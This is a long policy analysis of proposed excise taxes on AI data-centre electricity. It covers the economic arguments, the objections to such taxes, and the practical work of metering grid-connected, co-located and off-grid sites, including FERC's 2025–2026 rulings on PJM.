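In *Warren for TIME*, the text of a May op-ed in *Time* magazine, Warren (2026) calls for a "reasonable excise tax" on the energy that data centres use. She argues mainly that the public should share in the gains from AI, because AI learned from human work, federal research money helped pay for it, and its data centres use American land and a shared grid. She adds that the tax should grow with a data centre's size, and that the trillion-dollar companies that own or operate most AI data centres can afford it. The money would go towards health care, education, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance. Warren presents the excise as a starting point, alongside a wealth tax and higher taxes on corporations and capital gains.

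The op-ed gives no rate, but a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to any data centre with more than 1 MW of power capacity. The charge would apply to both grid power and power generated on site, according to the announcement on Capitol Releases. Techstrong IT calculates that a 100 MW data centre running continuously would owe about $8.76 million a year. Salinas expects the bill to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 TWh of taxable electricity. If American data centres reach the 649 TWh that Smith and colleagues project for 2030, the same rate would raise up to $6.5 billion. The bill went to committee in August 2026. Virginia already has a state tax on data-centre electricity.

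Gao and colleagues call energy a "direct, easy-to-understand, and measurable indicator of usage" because harder requests take more computing and therefore more electricity. Asking a model to name the largest ocean uses far less electricity than asking for a two-page product description, yet each would count as one API call. They also note that governments already decide which power plants and power lines to approve. Their argument works best for a single model on a single type of chip, because chips differ widely in efficiency.

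Economists have also modelled electricity taxes as a way to slow automation. Gasteiger, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Electricity Use of Automation or How to Tax Robots?*, start from an economy in which

output = *A* × *K*^α × (*φZ* + *L*)^(1−α)

Here *A* is productivity, *K* is traditional machinery and buildings, *Z* is automation capital such as robots and AI, and *L* is the number of workers. One unit of automation does the work of *φ* workers, and *α* sets how much traditional capital contributes. Both kinds of capital need electricity. Investors put their savings into whichever kind earns more, until the returns are equal. A tax on electricity reduces both returns, but it does more damage to the kind that uses more electricity. It therefore shifts investment from automation to traditional capital if

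*e*_Z ÷ *e*_K > 1 + *t*

where *e*_Z and *e*_K are the electricity that one unit of each kind uses and *t* is the rate of any existing robot tax. With no robot tax, automation only has to be the more electricity-hungry of the two. An electricity tax then has much the same effect on investment as a robot tax, and it is easier to collect, since nobody has to define a robot.

It is unclear whether the condition holds. Gasteiger and colleagues estimate 1.54 kWh per dollar of capital for American manufacturing and 2.05 kWh per dollar for an industrial robot, and conclude that robots probably meet the condition. Their comparison is unsound because the robot's figure covers 14 years of use, while the manufacturing figure divides a single year's energy by the value of the capital stock. In one year the robot uses only about 0.15 kWh per dollar. The manufacturing figure also includes fuels, not just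 electricity, so a like-for-like comparison could go either way. Gasteiger and colleagues say the question needs more research for AI. If AI uses less electricity per dollar than other capital, a general electricity tax would favour it.

An excise on data centres alone would raise the cost of running AI but leave factory machinery untaxed, so in the model it would shift investment away from AI whatever the two intensities were.

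### Objections and replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argues that treating electricity consumption as the problem targets the scale of AI instead of its impact. According to its *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, data centres will account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. Similar growth in data centres raises household bills in some regions but not in others. In some places, utilities pay generators a reservation fee based on forecast demand, so a forecast of AI load can raise bills before anyone builds a data centre. Elsewhere, generators earn money only for the power they deliver, so the same growth doesn't raise bills this way. A uniform tax per kilowatt-hour would charge data centres the same rate in both kinds of region.

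ITIF wants federal agencies to develop measures of energy per unit of work, such as the electricity needed to train a given model or produce a token. These would be useful for comparing efficiency, but they cannot replace a measure of scale. A company that halved its energy per token and produced four times as many tokens would look twice as efficient while using twice as much electricity. Someone who wants to know how many resources a company commands needs to measure scale. ITIF's objection is strong against a tax meant to correct harm, and the best answer to it is a tax rate that varies by place and time.

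A tax on electricity would charge owners of older chips more for the same work. For the same 8-bit work, the owner of an H100 would pay about 3.5 times as much as the owner of a Rubin chip. The extra cost would fall on organisations that cannot afford the newest chips, probably including universities and small companies. The blogger djarid (2026) defends this as an incentive in *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong*, arguing that a company with one efficient server should pay less than one whose old data centre draws twice the power for the same output. This is a fair argument if the tax is a charge for using electricity, but a weaker one if the tax is supposed to fall on AI's output or gains.

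At the rates under discussion, both the penalty and the incentive are small. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1.7 kW, including cooling, so a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour comes to roughly $150 a year, far too little to justify replacing the chip.

Computing is easier to move than most industries because its product travels by cable. Training is especially easy to move, since no user is waiting for an answer. Senator Mike Rounds told Fulton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*, that if the United States taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere", and that he would rather see decisions made in the United States than in China. Leddy reports a related complaint from the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low taxes, that the current Senate proposals on data centres may push investment overseas because they do not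 cover foreign data centres.

The risk of operators moving abroad also depends on the size of the tax. One cent per kilowatt-hour adds less than two cents to the hourly cost of running an H100, which rents for well over a dollar an hour. Few operators would leave the country to avoid that, because they would need land, grid connections and construction elsewhere, but a state that charged it might lose new sites to its neighbours. At much higher rates, the risk of operators leaving the country becomes serious. Faivre and Cen recommend that jurisdictions coordinate, or tax the purchase of AI services too, because customers are harder to move than servers. The Senate staff paper leaves open how to treat foreign data centres. A government could tax imported AI services according to the electricity used to provide them, but it would have to estimate the amount because it would have no meter to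 read.

**Profit.** Electricity use is a poor guide to who makes money from AI. Nvidia makes enormous profits selling chips, but its customers' data centres use most of the electricity to run them. A developer that loses money on every user would owe the excise from its first day. Supporters can reply that this is an advantage, because the tax raises revenue while profit taxes on the AI developers raise none.

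Economists have a deeper objection, which is that businesses use AI to produce other things, so a tax on its inputs raises costs throughout the economy. The usual comparison is with taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Albrecht counts levies on data-centre electricity as compute taxes, which he considers about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, therefore separate final AI services, which consumers buy for themselves, from productive capital. A token tax can follow that distinction by exempting business customers, but an electricity tax cannot, because the meter does not show who is using the AI. The best reply is that the tax system already favours data centres through the sales-tax exemptions and accelerated write-offs that Ramzanali lists, so a small excise would offset part of an existing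 distortion, although repealing those preferences would do so more directly.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* criticizes lawmakers for arguing about which tax to use before deciding what it should achieve. Faivre and Cen suggest choosing the tax base according to the tax's purpose. A tax can better correct harm when its base is closer to the harmful activity, and better share gains when its base is closer to profits or revenue. They add a third purpose, funding AI oversight.

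Electricity is strongest as a tax base when the aim is to correct local harm. Such a tax can cover all data centres, but its rate should depend on local conditions. The AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* recommends that localities charge more on days of energy emergency, such as heatwaves. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, suggests adjusting the tax each year if the operator brings down household electricity rates by at least 1%.

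Some of the harm comes from capacity rather than consumption. If a utility builds lines for a data centre that then uses less power than expected, other customers may have to cover the cost. Ohio has dealt with this through utility charges that require large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

Electricity is a weak tax base for sharing AI's gains. Salinas's $1.76 billion is about 2% of the $75 billion in tax breaks that the five technology companies received in 2025. Raising $75 billion from 176 TWh would require a rate of about 43 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what the power costs. Operators would then cut back or leave. Gordon and Patel see this conflict in every AI tax, because a rate high enough to change behaviour also shrinks the base. They favour heavier taxes on capital income in general, where most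 of AI's gains are likely to go. An electricity excise could still provide some revenue before AI developers become profitable.

Funding oversight takes far less money. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates advanced models, up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. A charge of one hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $17.6 million from the same 176 TWh, and would hardly encourage relocation or penalize older chips. Fees on tobacco companies, which help pay for the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco, are a precedent. The charge would only roughly match the oversight each company needs, since a video-streaming company might pay more than a small developer whose models need close inspection. Charging only sites that exceed a minimum size and are full of accelerators would remove some of this mismatch.

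## How is a data centre metered on the grid or beside a power plant?

A tax per kilowatt-hour needs a meter reading that both the operator and the tax authority accept. If a data centre is on the public grid, the utility already takes such a reading for billing. If it is beside a power plant, the meter at the grid connection can miss most of the electricity it uses. Utilities and plant owners in the United States have argued since 2024 about how to charge these sites for using the grid, and federal decisions in the dispute now affect what operators have to meter.

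### From the power line to the bill

Large data centres often take power at more than 100,000 volts, far too much for a meter. *Instrument transformers* scale the voltage and current down by fixed ratios before they reach the meter. Suppose a 100 MW facility connects at 138,000 volts, so each of its three wires carries about 418 amperes. Voltage transformers with a ratio of 1,200 to 1 pass 115 volts to the meter, and current transformers with a ratio of 120 to 1 pass about 3.5 amperes. The meter registers 694 watts, and multiplying by 144,000 (1,200 × 120) gives 100 MW.

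An error in the multiplier can distort the measurement more than a faulty meter. If installers fit current transformers with a ratio of 160 to 1 and the utility's records still list 120 to 1, the bill will show a 100 MW load as 75 MW, even though the meter will pass every accuracy test. An auditor should check the transformers' nameplates against the billing records.

The meter samples voltage and current many times a second and multiplies them to get power. It adds up the energy over each interval, commonly 15 minutes or an hour, and stores the total with a time stamp. A data centre drawing a steady 100 MW uses 25 MWh in each 15-minute interval. A certified meter's design has passed tests under a national standard, and the utility seals the meter and retests it from time to time. Meters at sites with generation also keep separate totals for electricity flowing in (imports) and out (exports).

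A meter's *accuracy class* is its maximum percentage error under the standard's reference conditions. The American standard for high-accuracy meters has classes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A class 0.2 meter with voltage and current transformers of class 0.15 could be wrong by about 0.5% if all three errors were in the same direction. A 100 MW facility uses 876 GWh in a year, so the error would be about 4.4 GWh, or what about 400 American homes use in a year.

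The utility links each meter to an account, which has a legal name, a service address and a rate. A large customer's bill usually includes an energy charge for the month's megawatt-hours and a demand charge for the interval when it used the most power, so billing records show both consumption and peak power.

### Several accounts and many tenants

Operators build campuses in phases, and each building may have its own connection, meter and account, sometimes in the name of a different subsidiary. A regulator can add the meters' totals to find the campus's energy use, but has to add the readings interval by interval to find its peak, because the buildings may peak at different times of day. For example, three buildings with peaks of 45, 40 and 35 MW, which add up to 120 MW, might never draw more than 105 MW together.

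Separate accounts also make it easy to avoid a threshold. A 120 MW campus with three 40 MW accounts would escape a rule that applied to accounts above 50 MW. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity in the United States, has proposed a definition that would prevent this. According to the law firm Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), a "large load" would be a commercial or industrial customer at a single site, behind one or more connection points, with a peak of at least 50 MW and a connection of at least 69,000 volts. A company could still divide its load among neighbouring sites or affiliates, so a reporting law would also need a rule on common ownership.

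In a colocation building, the landlord usually holds the utility account. The landlord can install a *sub-meter* on the supply to each tenant's servers and then share out the cooling and other overhead in proportion:

tenant's electricity = tenant's sub-meter reading × (building total ÷ sum of all tenants' readings)

Suppose the revenue meter records 30,000 MWh in a month, and the sub-meters of tenants A, B and C record 15,000, 7,500 and 2,500 MWh. The tenants' equipment used 25,000 MWh altogether, so the building's PUE is 1.2. The formula assigns 18,000 MWh to A, 9,000 to B and 3,000 to C.

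The formula assumes that every tenant needs the same overhead per unit of computing. A tenant with efficient liquid cooling would be assigned some of the electricity used for its neighbours' air conditioning, unless the landlord also meters the cooling equipment that serves each hall. Sub-meters can also be less accurate than revenue meters, and the utility does not test them. But the revenue meter can be used to check the total. If the landlord left out a tenant's 7,500 MWh, the building's apparent PUE would rise from 1.2 to 1.7, which would be a reason to inspect the building.

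Tenant A may not be an AI developer either. If A is a cloud company that rents two-thirds of its servers to a developer, the developer's share is 12,000 of A's 18,000 MWh. Rack meters can confirm this if the developer has its own racks. If customers share the servers, A has to divide the electricity using its scheduling logs, and an auditor has to trust or test those logs. A regulator that wanted to attribute the building's electricity to developers would need the landlord to name its tenants and the cloud companies to name their largest customers. Each set of figures would have to add up to the meter reading above it.

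### Where the second meter goes

FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) defines a co-located load as one connected on the power plant's side of the grid connection. The plant's power can therefore reach the load without passing through the meter at that connection.

A meter at the grid connection cannot measure the load of a data centre beside a power plant, because it records only the power left over after the data centre has taken its share. If a nuclear reactor produces 1,000 MW after running its own pumps and other equipment, and the data centre next door normally uses 500 MW, the meter shows 500 MW of exports. It would also show 500 MW if the reactor were producing 700 MW and the data centre were using 200 MW.

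Recording the data centre's full consumption requires a second meter on the line between the plant's switchyard and the data centre, before the data centre's own transformers, cooling and servers. If there are several lines, each needs a meter, including any separate backup supply from the local utility. These meters give *gross* readings, which cover all the electricity the data centre takes in, whether from the reactor or the grid. *Net* metering subtracts the generation on the site.

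The difference is clearest when the reactor shuts down for refuelling, which typically happens every 18 to 24 months and takes about a month. If the data centre is allowed to draw power from the grid, the flow at the grid connection reverses. The table assumes that the data centre runs at full load all year, refuelling takes 30 days, and the plant needs no power while shut down.

| Meter | Normal operation | During refuelling | Whole year |
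|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor output | 1,000 MW | 0 MW | 8,040 GWh |
| Grid connection | 500 MW out | 500 MW in | 4,020 GWh out, 360 GWh in |
| Line to data centre | 500 MW | 500 MW | 4,380 GWh |

An authority that counted only imports at the grid connection would record 360 GWh of electricity use, about 8% of the data centre's true consumption. If it subtracted imports from exports, the site would appear to supply 3,660 GWh to the grid and use nothing. At the 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in Salinas's bill, the operator would owe $43.8 million on true consumption, $3.6 million on imports and nothing on the annual net figure.

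The authority could instead calculate the load by subtracting exports from the reactor's output. But if each meter can be wrong by 0.5%, the errors could reach 5 MW on the reactor's output and 2.5 MW on the exports, which together are 1.5% of the data centre's load, compared with 0.5% for a direct reading. It is better to keep all three meters and use the subtraction as a check, because a persistent mismatch would point to a faulty meter or an unmetered line.

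A gas plant can make the meter at the grid connection even less informative. American nuclear plants normally run at constant output, so when the data centre uses 100 MW less, exports rise by 100 MW. A gas plant about the same size as the data centre can adjust its output to match the data centre's load, keeping the meter reading close to zero all year.

### Talen and Amazon at Susquehanna

In March 2024, Amazon bought its campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear station from Talen Energy, the station's majority owner, which had built the campus. The station's two reactors have a combined output of about 2,500 MW, of which up to 960 MW was to go directly to the campus. Talen later told FERC that the data centre was not a customer of the transmission network and had no right to backup power from it. If both reactors stopped, the data centre would have had to rely on its own generators or shut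 down.

The plant's existing grid agreement allowed 300 MW of co-located load. In June 2024 PJM Interconnection, the regional grid operator, asked FERC to approve an amendment that raised the limit to 480 MW. The utility groups Exelon and American Electric Power objected that the arrangement would let the data centre avoid its share of grid costs. On 1 November 2024 FERC rejected the amendment by two votes to one. The majority found that PJM had not justified departing from its standard agreement. The 300 MW limit stayed in place, and the ruling did not ban co-location. FERC upheld the decision in April 2025.

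In June 2025 Talen and Amazon announced a larger contract, for up to 1,920 MW through 2042. Under it, the campus would move "in front of the meter" after work on the transmission lines, which Talen expected to finish in spring 2026. The plant would then send all its output to the grid, the local utility PPL would deliver electricity to the campus, and Talen would act as Amazon's retail supplier.

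This makes the metering simple. If the data centre in the reactor example made the same change, the plant's meter would show 1,000 MW of exports and the data centre's own revenue meter would show 500 MW of consumption, although the power might still travel only a short distance. During refuelling, the plant's exports would fall to zero and the data centre's reading would not change. The contract can't replace that reading, because its 1,920 MW is a maximum and Amazon can use some of it at other sites in Pennsylvania.

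### The argument over net and gross charges

PJM covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, an area with more than 67 million people by FERC's count. It bases a customer's transmission charge on the customer's demand during the annual peak in its zone. Since 2004, PJM's rules have let customers with their own generation subtract it from that demand. PJM had in mind much smaller customers, "like a warehouse with solar panels". Under the same rule, the 500 MW data centre would pay nothing for transmission as long as the reactor was running in the peak hour. It could draw 500 MW from the grid for a month in spring, when demand is low, while the reactor was being refuelled, and the charge would not change.

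A group of transmission-owning utilities told FERC that this would be unfair because the data centre benefits from the grid for every hour it is connected. It could draw power at any moment, so the utilities have to build lines for its full load. They estimated that exempting a 480 MW co-located load near Chicago from network charges would save it about $121 million a year and add $25.57 to a typical household's annual bill. If the load ran constantly, the saving would be 2.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost three times the tax in Salinas's bill. The utilities added that loads beside nuclear plants depend on the grid to balance changes in their demand, and that only a data centre with no grid connection can do without transmission service.

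Constellation, which owns a large fleet of nuclear plants, replied that customers should pay for their use of the grid. FERC had accepted that principle in 2004, and PJM applied it to factories with generators behind the meter. Constellation saw no physical or economic reason to treat a data centre differently because of its size. It also argued that requiring full network service would force utilities to build lines that a flexible data centre would never need. It estimated that connecting a 1,000 MW load costs about $126 million, which all customers would share. Citing a Duke University study, it said PJM could connect nearly 18 GW of large new loads without building more capacity if those loads cut their use by 0.5% a year.

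Much of the disagreement is about whether a data centre can reliably avoid drawing grid power when the reactor beside it stops. Automatic switches can disconnect the data centre, and a former head of transmission planning at PJM testified for Constellation that the main and backup switches were very unlikely to fail together. PJM answered that such systems do sometimes fail, and if one did, the grid would suddenly have to supply hundreds of megawatts. PJM thought a few sites of this kind might be tolerable, but that the risk grows with their number.

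The two sides were closer than their opening positions suggest. Constellation accepted that co-located loads might owe a standby charge and some payment for balancing services. Unlike the other utilities, AES Ohio and PSE&G, whose parent company owns nuclear plants, supported charges based on net use.

The utilities have the better argument if a data centre keeps the right to full backup, since the grid must be ready to supply 500 MW even if it rarely does, but the plant owners do if the data centre gives up that right and equipment limits what it can draw from the grid. Neither argument justifies leaving the load unmetered. A grid operator can bill a customer on its net demand and still record its gross demand, which is the figure required for a tax on AI data centres or a register of them, whatever the customer owes for transmission.

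### What FERC decided for PJM

On 18 December 2025 FERC ruled that PJM's existing rules for co-located load were unclear and unreasonable. The vote was 5–0, according to the law firm Akerman's *FERC Directs PJM to Establish New Rules and Guidelines for Co-Located Load*. FERC ordered PJM to offer four kinds of service. The last column shows how each applies to the 500 MW data centre while its reactor is shut down.

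| Service | What the grid supplies | During refuelling |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | The full load at any time | 500 MW |
| Interim network service | The full load, with interruptions, until grid upgrades are complete | 500 MW unless PJM interrupts it |
| Firm contract demand | Up to a fixed number of megawatts | 200 MW under a 200 MW contract |
| Non-firm contract demand | A reserved amount when the grid has room | The reserved amount, if available |

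A customer can combine the two contract services, for example with 200 MW of firm and 300 MW of non-firm supply. A customer that never intends to draw grid power has to sign up for non-firm service at 0 MW.

FERC requires charges for network service to be based on gross demand, so PJM needs a reading of the data centre's whole load. For the contract services, the load "must be separately metered from the associated generator", which is the job of the second meter in the reactor example. Customers with a firm contract pay for transmission and generating capacity based on the contracted megawatts. However, their charges for regulation, which corrects small imbalances from moment to moment, and black start, which restarts the grid after a blackout, are based on gross demand. FERC reasoned that every co-located load relies on these two services even when it takes no energy from the grid.

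Enforcing a penalty for drawing more than the contract allows also requires readings at the grid connection. With a 200 MW firm contract and no other service, a data centre that imported 230 MW during refuelling would be 30 MW over its limit. The gross meter alone could not show this, because it reads 500 MW in normal operation, when the data centre is within its limit.

FERC also ordered PJM to stop large customers from subtracting their own generation from their demand when they take network service. PJM must supply these customers if their generators fail, yet it had not counted their full demand when planning power lines and reserves. Customers below a size threshold could continue to subtract their generation, and those above it would have a three-year transition, with exceptions for some existing contracts. PJM's *Update Regarding BTMG Reforms and New Transmission Service Products*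 (2026) gives 50 MW as the threshold PJM intended to request, or 200 MW if FERC refused its plans for existing arrangements.

Six months later, on 18 June 2026, FERC upheld most of the decision. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) extends the new services to customers with generation behind the meter, provided they can limit what they draw from the grid. It also exempts some industrial sites where the load stops when the generator does. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) notes that the threshold for subtracting generation must depend on the size of the load, not the generator's nameplate capacity. This makes the rule harder to avoid, because splitting the generation into smaller units would not reduce the load.

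Exelon and FirstEnergy, another utility group, had argued that a data centre beside a nuclear plant uses the grid much like any other customer, since the reactor cannot run without a grid connection. FERC disagreed because at least part of the data centre's energy comes from the plant without using the transmission system. It therefore let data centres beside nuclear plants choose the contract services.

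FERC's June decision left the technical standards for metering unsettled. PJM had proposed to develop requirements for meters, data exchange and *telemetry*, the live readings that a site sends to the grid operator's control room. FERC declined to adopt the proposal because it lacked detail, and gave PJM 60 days to file rules that would let it monitor each load and limit the power each one draws from the grid. Control room operators need telemetry to see within seconds that a data centre has exceeded its limit, while a tax authority can wait for a certified monthly total from a revenue meter.

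PJM also wanted customers with both firm and non-firm service to take them through separate cables. FERC found that PJM had not justified this, and suggested that PJM could treat power on a single cable as firm up to the contract limit and as non-firm above it. One interval meter could then serve both contracts. If the firm limit was 200 MW and the site imported 320 MW, 120 MW would count as non-firm.

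FERC postponed a decision on whether customers who draw little or no power from the grid should pay an extra charge for relying on it. Troutman Energy Report describes Commissioner Judy Chang's concern that such customers could shift costs to others. Separate metering will at least give FERC evidence of how much grid power these customers use.

### Rules for other large loads

Also on 18 June 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, including PJM, to justify or change their rules for connecting large loads. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* lists five subjects the operators had to address, among them co-location, behind-the-meter generation and services for flexible loads. The law firm Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that these orders did not themselves change any operator's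 rules. They therefore created no new metering duty outside PJM.

In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large loads that lacked matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). States regulate retail electricity sales, including ordinary utility service to most data centres, so they will continue to set many of the rules on meters and accounts.

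On 16 November, the grid operators filed their proposals in response to the June orders. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and generators together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible loads, cost transparency, and customers that bring their own generating capacity.

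FERC's proposed 50 MW definition of a large load would be a convenient basis for a national register of data centres, because it covers a whole site however many connections it has. But Orrick notes that the definition excludes co-located sites, so a register that copied it would leave out the 500 MW data centre beside the reactor, unless lawmakers added co-located sites and required a gross reading from each.

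## How can on-site and off-grid generation be measured?

If a data centre has its own power plant, the operator has to install and read the meters, because no utility does. Generators use the same kinds of meter as grid connections. Checking the operator's figures is harder and requires records from other parties, such as the company that delivers the gas.

### Announced plants and operating plants

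A new grid connection can take years, so many developers in the United States now plan to build gas plants beside their data centres. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026) summarises the magazine's finding that developers had announced more than 100 such plants by October 2026, with a combined capacity of over 115 GW. In late November, a tracker run by Cleanview, which researches data centres and power projects, listed 116 plants totalling 126.553 GW.

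Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Of the tracker's total, 4.9 GW (about 4%) was operating and 15.8 GW (about 12%) was under construction. The other 106 GW or so was only planned or permitted.

Other counts fall between planned and operating capacity, or exceed both. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI supply chain, counts only binding equipment orders and finds 75 GW, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter of 2026. Latitude Media's *The problem with the US gas bonanza for data centers* cites Global Energy Monitor's much higher figure of about 189 GW of gas capacity in development for data centres, which may include plants that also feed the grid.

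Only the operating plants supply electricity to AI today. Their capacity nearly doubled between June and October, and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026).

Generators with a capacity of 4.9 GW would produce 43 TWh a year if they ran without a break. The IEA allows 30 to 70% extra capacity for spare generators, so the plants could support a steady load of 2.9 to 3.8 GW, or 25 to 33 TWh a year. That is 5 to 7% of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2025. Adding the plants under construction would raise the range to 107 to 139 TWh a year. A national total based on utility bills would miss nearly all of this electricity.

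### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Gas plants at data centres use three main kinds of generator. A *simple-cycle turbine* works like a jet engine and releases its hot exhaust into the air. A *reciprocating engine* has pistons, like a car engine. A *fuel cell* converts gas to electricity chemically, without burning it. Large utility plants more often use a *combined-cycle* design, in which the exhaust from a gas turbine makes steam for a second turbine.

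In *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, the climate scientist Hausfather (2026) uses Cleanview's data to estimate the mix of generating equipment at planned off-grid sites. Simple-cycle turbines account for about 46% of capacity, engines for 34% and fuel cells for 14%, with almost no combined-cycle plants. Cleanview had identified the equipment for only about 30% of planned capacity, so these shares could change substantially.

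The size of each unit determines how many meters a site needs. One turbine in Cleanview's equipment library produces 38 MW, and one popular gas engine produces 3.3 MW, so a 100 MW supply takes three of the turbines or 31 of the engines, not counting spares. Some sites use both. A plant that the pipeline company Williams is building for Meta in Ohio has 22 turbines and engines with a combined capacity of 278 MW. Thomas also found developers using truck-mounted generators, which are easy to bring in and remove.

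Cleanview's tracker of on-site power covers gas plants, so it gives no comparable total for solar panels and batteries. Hausfather recommends adding solar panels and batteries to off-grid sites so that the sites burn less gas. Batteries complicate metering because they both take in and supply electricity.

### The site energy balance

The most direct measurement is a meter on every line into the data centre, which gives the same gross reading as at a site beside a nuclear plant. An authority can check it by adding up everything that the site's supply equipment produced and took in:

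consumption = grid imports + generation − exports − change in storage − plant use

*Generation* is the output at the generator's terminals, where its power cables leave the machine. *Plant use* is the electricity the power plant itself uses, such as for gas compressors, pumps and cooling fans. It is usually a few per cent of output at plants with turbines or engines. *Change in storage* is the rise in the energy held in the site's batteries over the period, and is negative if that energy falls.

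The table works through one day at a site with a grid connection, a gas plant, solar panels and a battery.

| Item | Energy |
|---|---|
| Grid imports | +200 MWh |
| Gas generation | +2,400 MWh |
| Solar generation | +300 MWh |
| Exports | −50 MWh |
| Rise in stored energy | −30 MWh |
| Plant use | −70 MWh |
| **Consumption** | **2,750 MWh** |

During the day the battery took in 120 MWh and gave back 80 MWh. Of the 40 MWh difference, 30 MWh stayed in the battery and 10 MWh turned into heat. The balance counts that 10 MWh as site consumption, which is reasonable because it is overhead, like UPS losses. The meters on the lines into the data centre should therefore read 2,740 MWh.

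If the operator lists the battery as a generator, the 80 MWh it discharges can easily be counted twice, because the gas and solar meters have already recorded the electricity that charged it. Repeated daily, the error would come to 29 GWh a year, about 3% of the site's consumption. The operator can avoid this by giving the battery a two-way meter and leaving its discharge out of the generation total.

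The storage term matters most over short intervals. A battery might supply a large part of the load in a single 15-minute interval. Over a year, the net change in its stored energy is negligible, and only its losses need to be counted.

If solar panels and a battery share an inverter, which converts their direct current to alternating current, a meter on the inverter's output counts the energy once, when it leaves. The calculation then needs no storage term, provided that the battery charges only from the panels. Fuel cells also produce direct current. A site that fed it to the racks without converting it would need a direct-current meter, because a standard revenue meter measures only alternating current.

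Plant use also needs a strict definition. If a tax exempts it, an operator could connect the data centre's chillers to the power plant's circuits and report their electricity as plant use. The rules should list the equipment that qualifies and require a sub-meter on its supply.

At an off-grid site, imports and exports are zero. Suppose the generator meters there show 72,000 MWh for a 30-day month, after subtracting the power plant's own use, but the lines into the data centre carried 80,000 MWh. The extra 8,000 MWh would point to an undeclared source averaging about 11 MW, or a faulty meter. The comparison would not reveal a generator with its own unmetered line to a building, which would take fuel records or an inspection to find.

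### Checking electricity against fuel

Gas suppliers measure what they deliver because they charge for it. To convert fuel to electricity, an authority divides by the *heat rate*, the fuel energy a generator burns for each unit of electricity:

electricity = fuel energy ÷ heat rate

American suppliers measure gas in MMBtu, or millions of British thermal units. A generator's heat rate is the amount of fuel it needs per MWh, which would be 3.41 MMBtu if it wasted nothing. From 1,000,000 MMBtu of gas, a site would produce about 154 GWh at a heat rate of 6.5 MMBtu per MWh, but only 100 GWh at a heat rate of 10. Fuel records therefore leave a wide range of possible output unless the authority also knows what kind of generator burned the gas.

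Hausfather's emissions estimates imply approximate heat rates for the generating equipment at data centres. He estimates that simple-cycle turbines emit about 705 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per MWh and engines about 740, including leaked methane. Burning 1 MMBtu of gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide. After allowing for the methane, the heat rates are about 10.5 MMBtu per MWh for turbines and 9 for engines. Engines use less fuel per MWh but have higher total emissions because about 2.8% of the methane passes through them unburned.

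| Generator | Approximate heat rate (MMBtu per MWh) | Electricity from 1,000,000 MMBtu |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 10.5 | 95 GWh |
| Reciprocating engine | 9 | 111 GWh |
| Fuel cell or combined-cycle plant | 6.5 to 7 | 143 to 154 GWh |

Even among generators of the same type, the heat rate varies with the model, age, weather and load. A turbine running at half power burns considerably more fuel per MWh than one at full power, and off-grid sites with many spare generators may run several at part load.

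An air permit can settle some of this uncertainty. According to a permit quoted by Cleanview, the operator of a campus at Goodnight, Texas, intends to run its turbines only at full load and to switch some off when the site needs less power. The heat rate at such a site should stay close to the manufacturer's full-load figure, and multiplying the number of turbines running by their rating would give a fair estimate of the site's output.

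Units are another source of error. Manufacturers often quote heat rates using the *lower heating value* of gas, which excludes the heat that leaves in water vapour. Suppliers in the United States bill by the *higher heating value*, which includes that heat and is about 11% greater. Dividing the billed energy by a heat rate from a data sheet could therefore overstate the electricity generated by about 11%.

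Once a site has good meters, the authority can compare its heat rate with the site's own record instead of a typical figure. At a plant with ten identical turbines and a normal heat rate of 10.5, for example, if one turbine's output went unmetered while it continued to burn gas from the same supply, the apparent heat rate would rise to 11.7, which should prompt an inspection. At a plant with 50 small engines, one unmetered engine would raise the apparent heat rate by only 2%, no more than a change in the weather might, so the fuel check could easily miss it.

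### Records from outside the site

Several organisations hold records that an operator cannot easily change, although each record misses some generators.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline deliveries | Total gas use by day or month | Diesel, gas that arrives by truck, the division among generators |
| Air permits | Permitted units and their limits | Units without permits, actual output |
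| Continuous emissions monitors | Pollution and often fuel use by the hour | Fuel cells, most small engines, many off-grid plants |
| Federal generator forms | Type and capacity of units of 1 MW or more | Smaller units, off-grid plants, many backup generators |
| Satellite photographs | Number and type of units outdoors | Output, units inside buildings |
| Thermal images | Units that are hot at that moment | Output, activity at other times |

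Pipeline delivery records are the hardest for a large plant to evade. A 1,000 MW load on simple-cycle turbines needs about 252,000 MMBtu of gas every day, far too much to bring in unnoticed. But one delivery point may serve several customers, and a site near a gas field could take gas from local wells without using a public pipeline.

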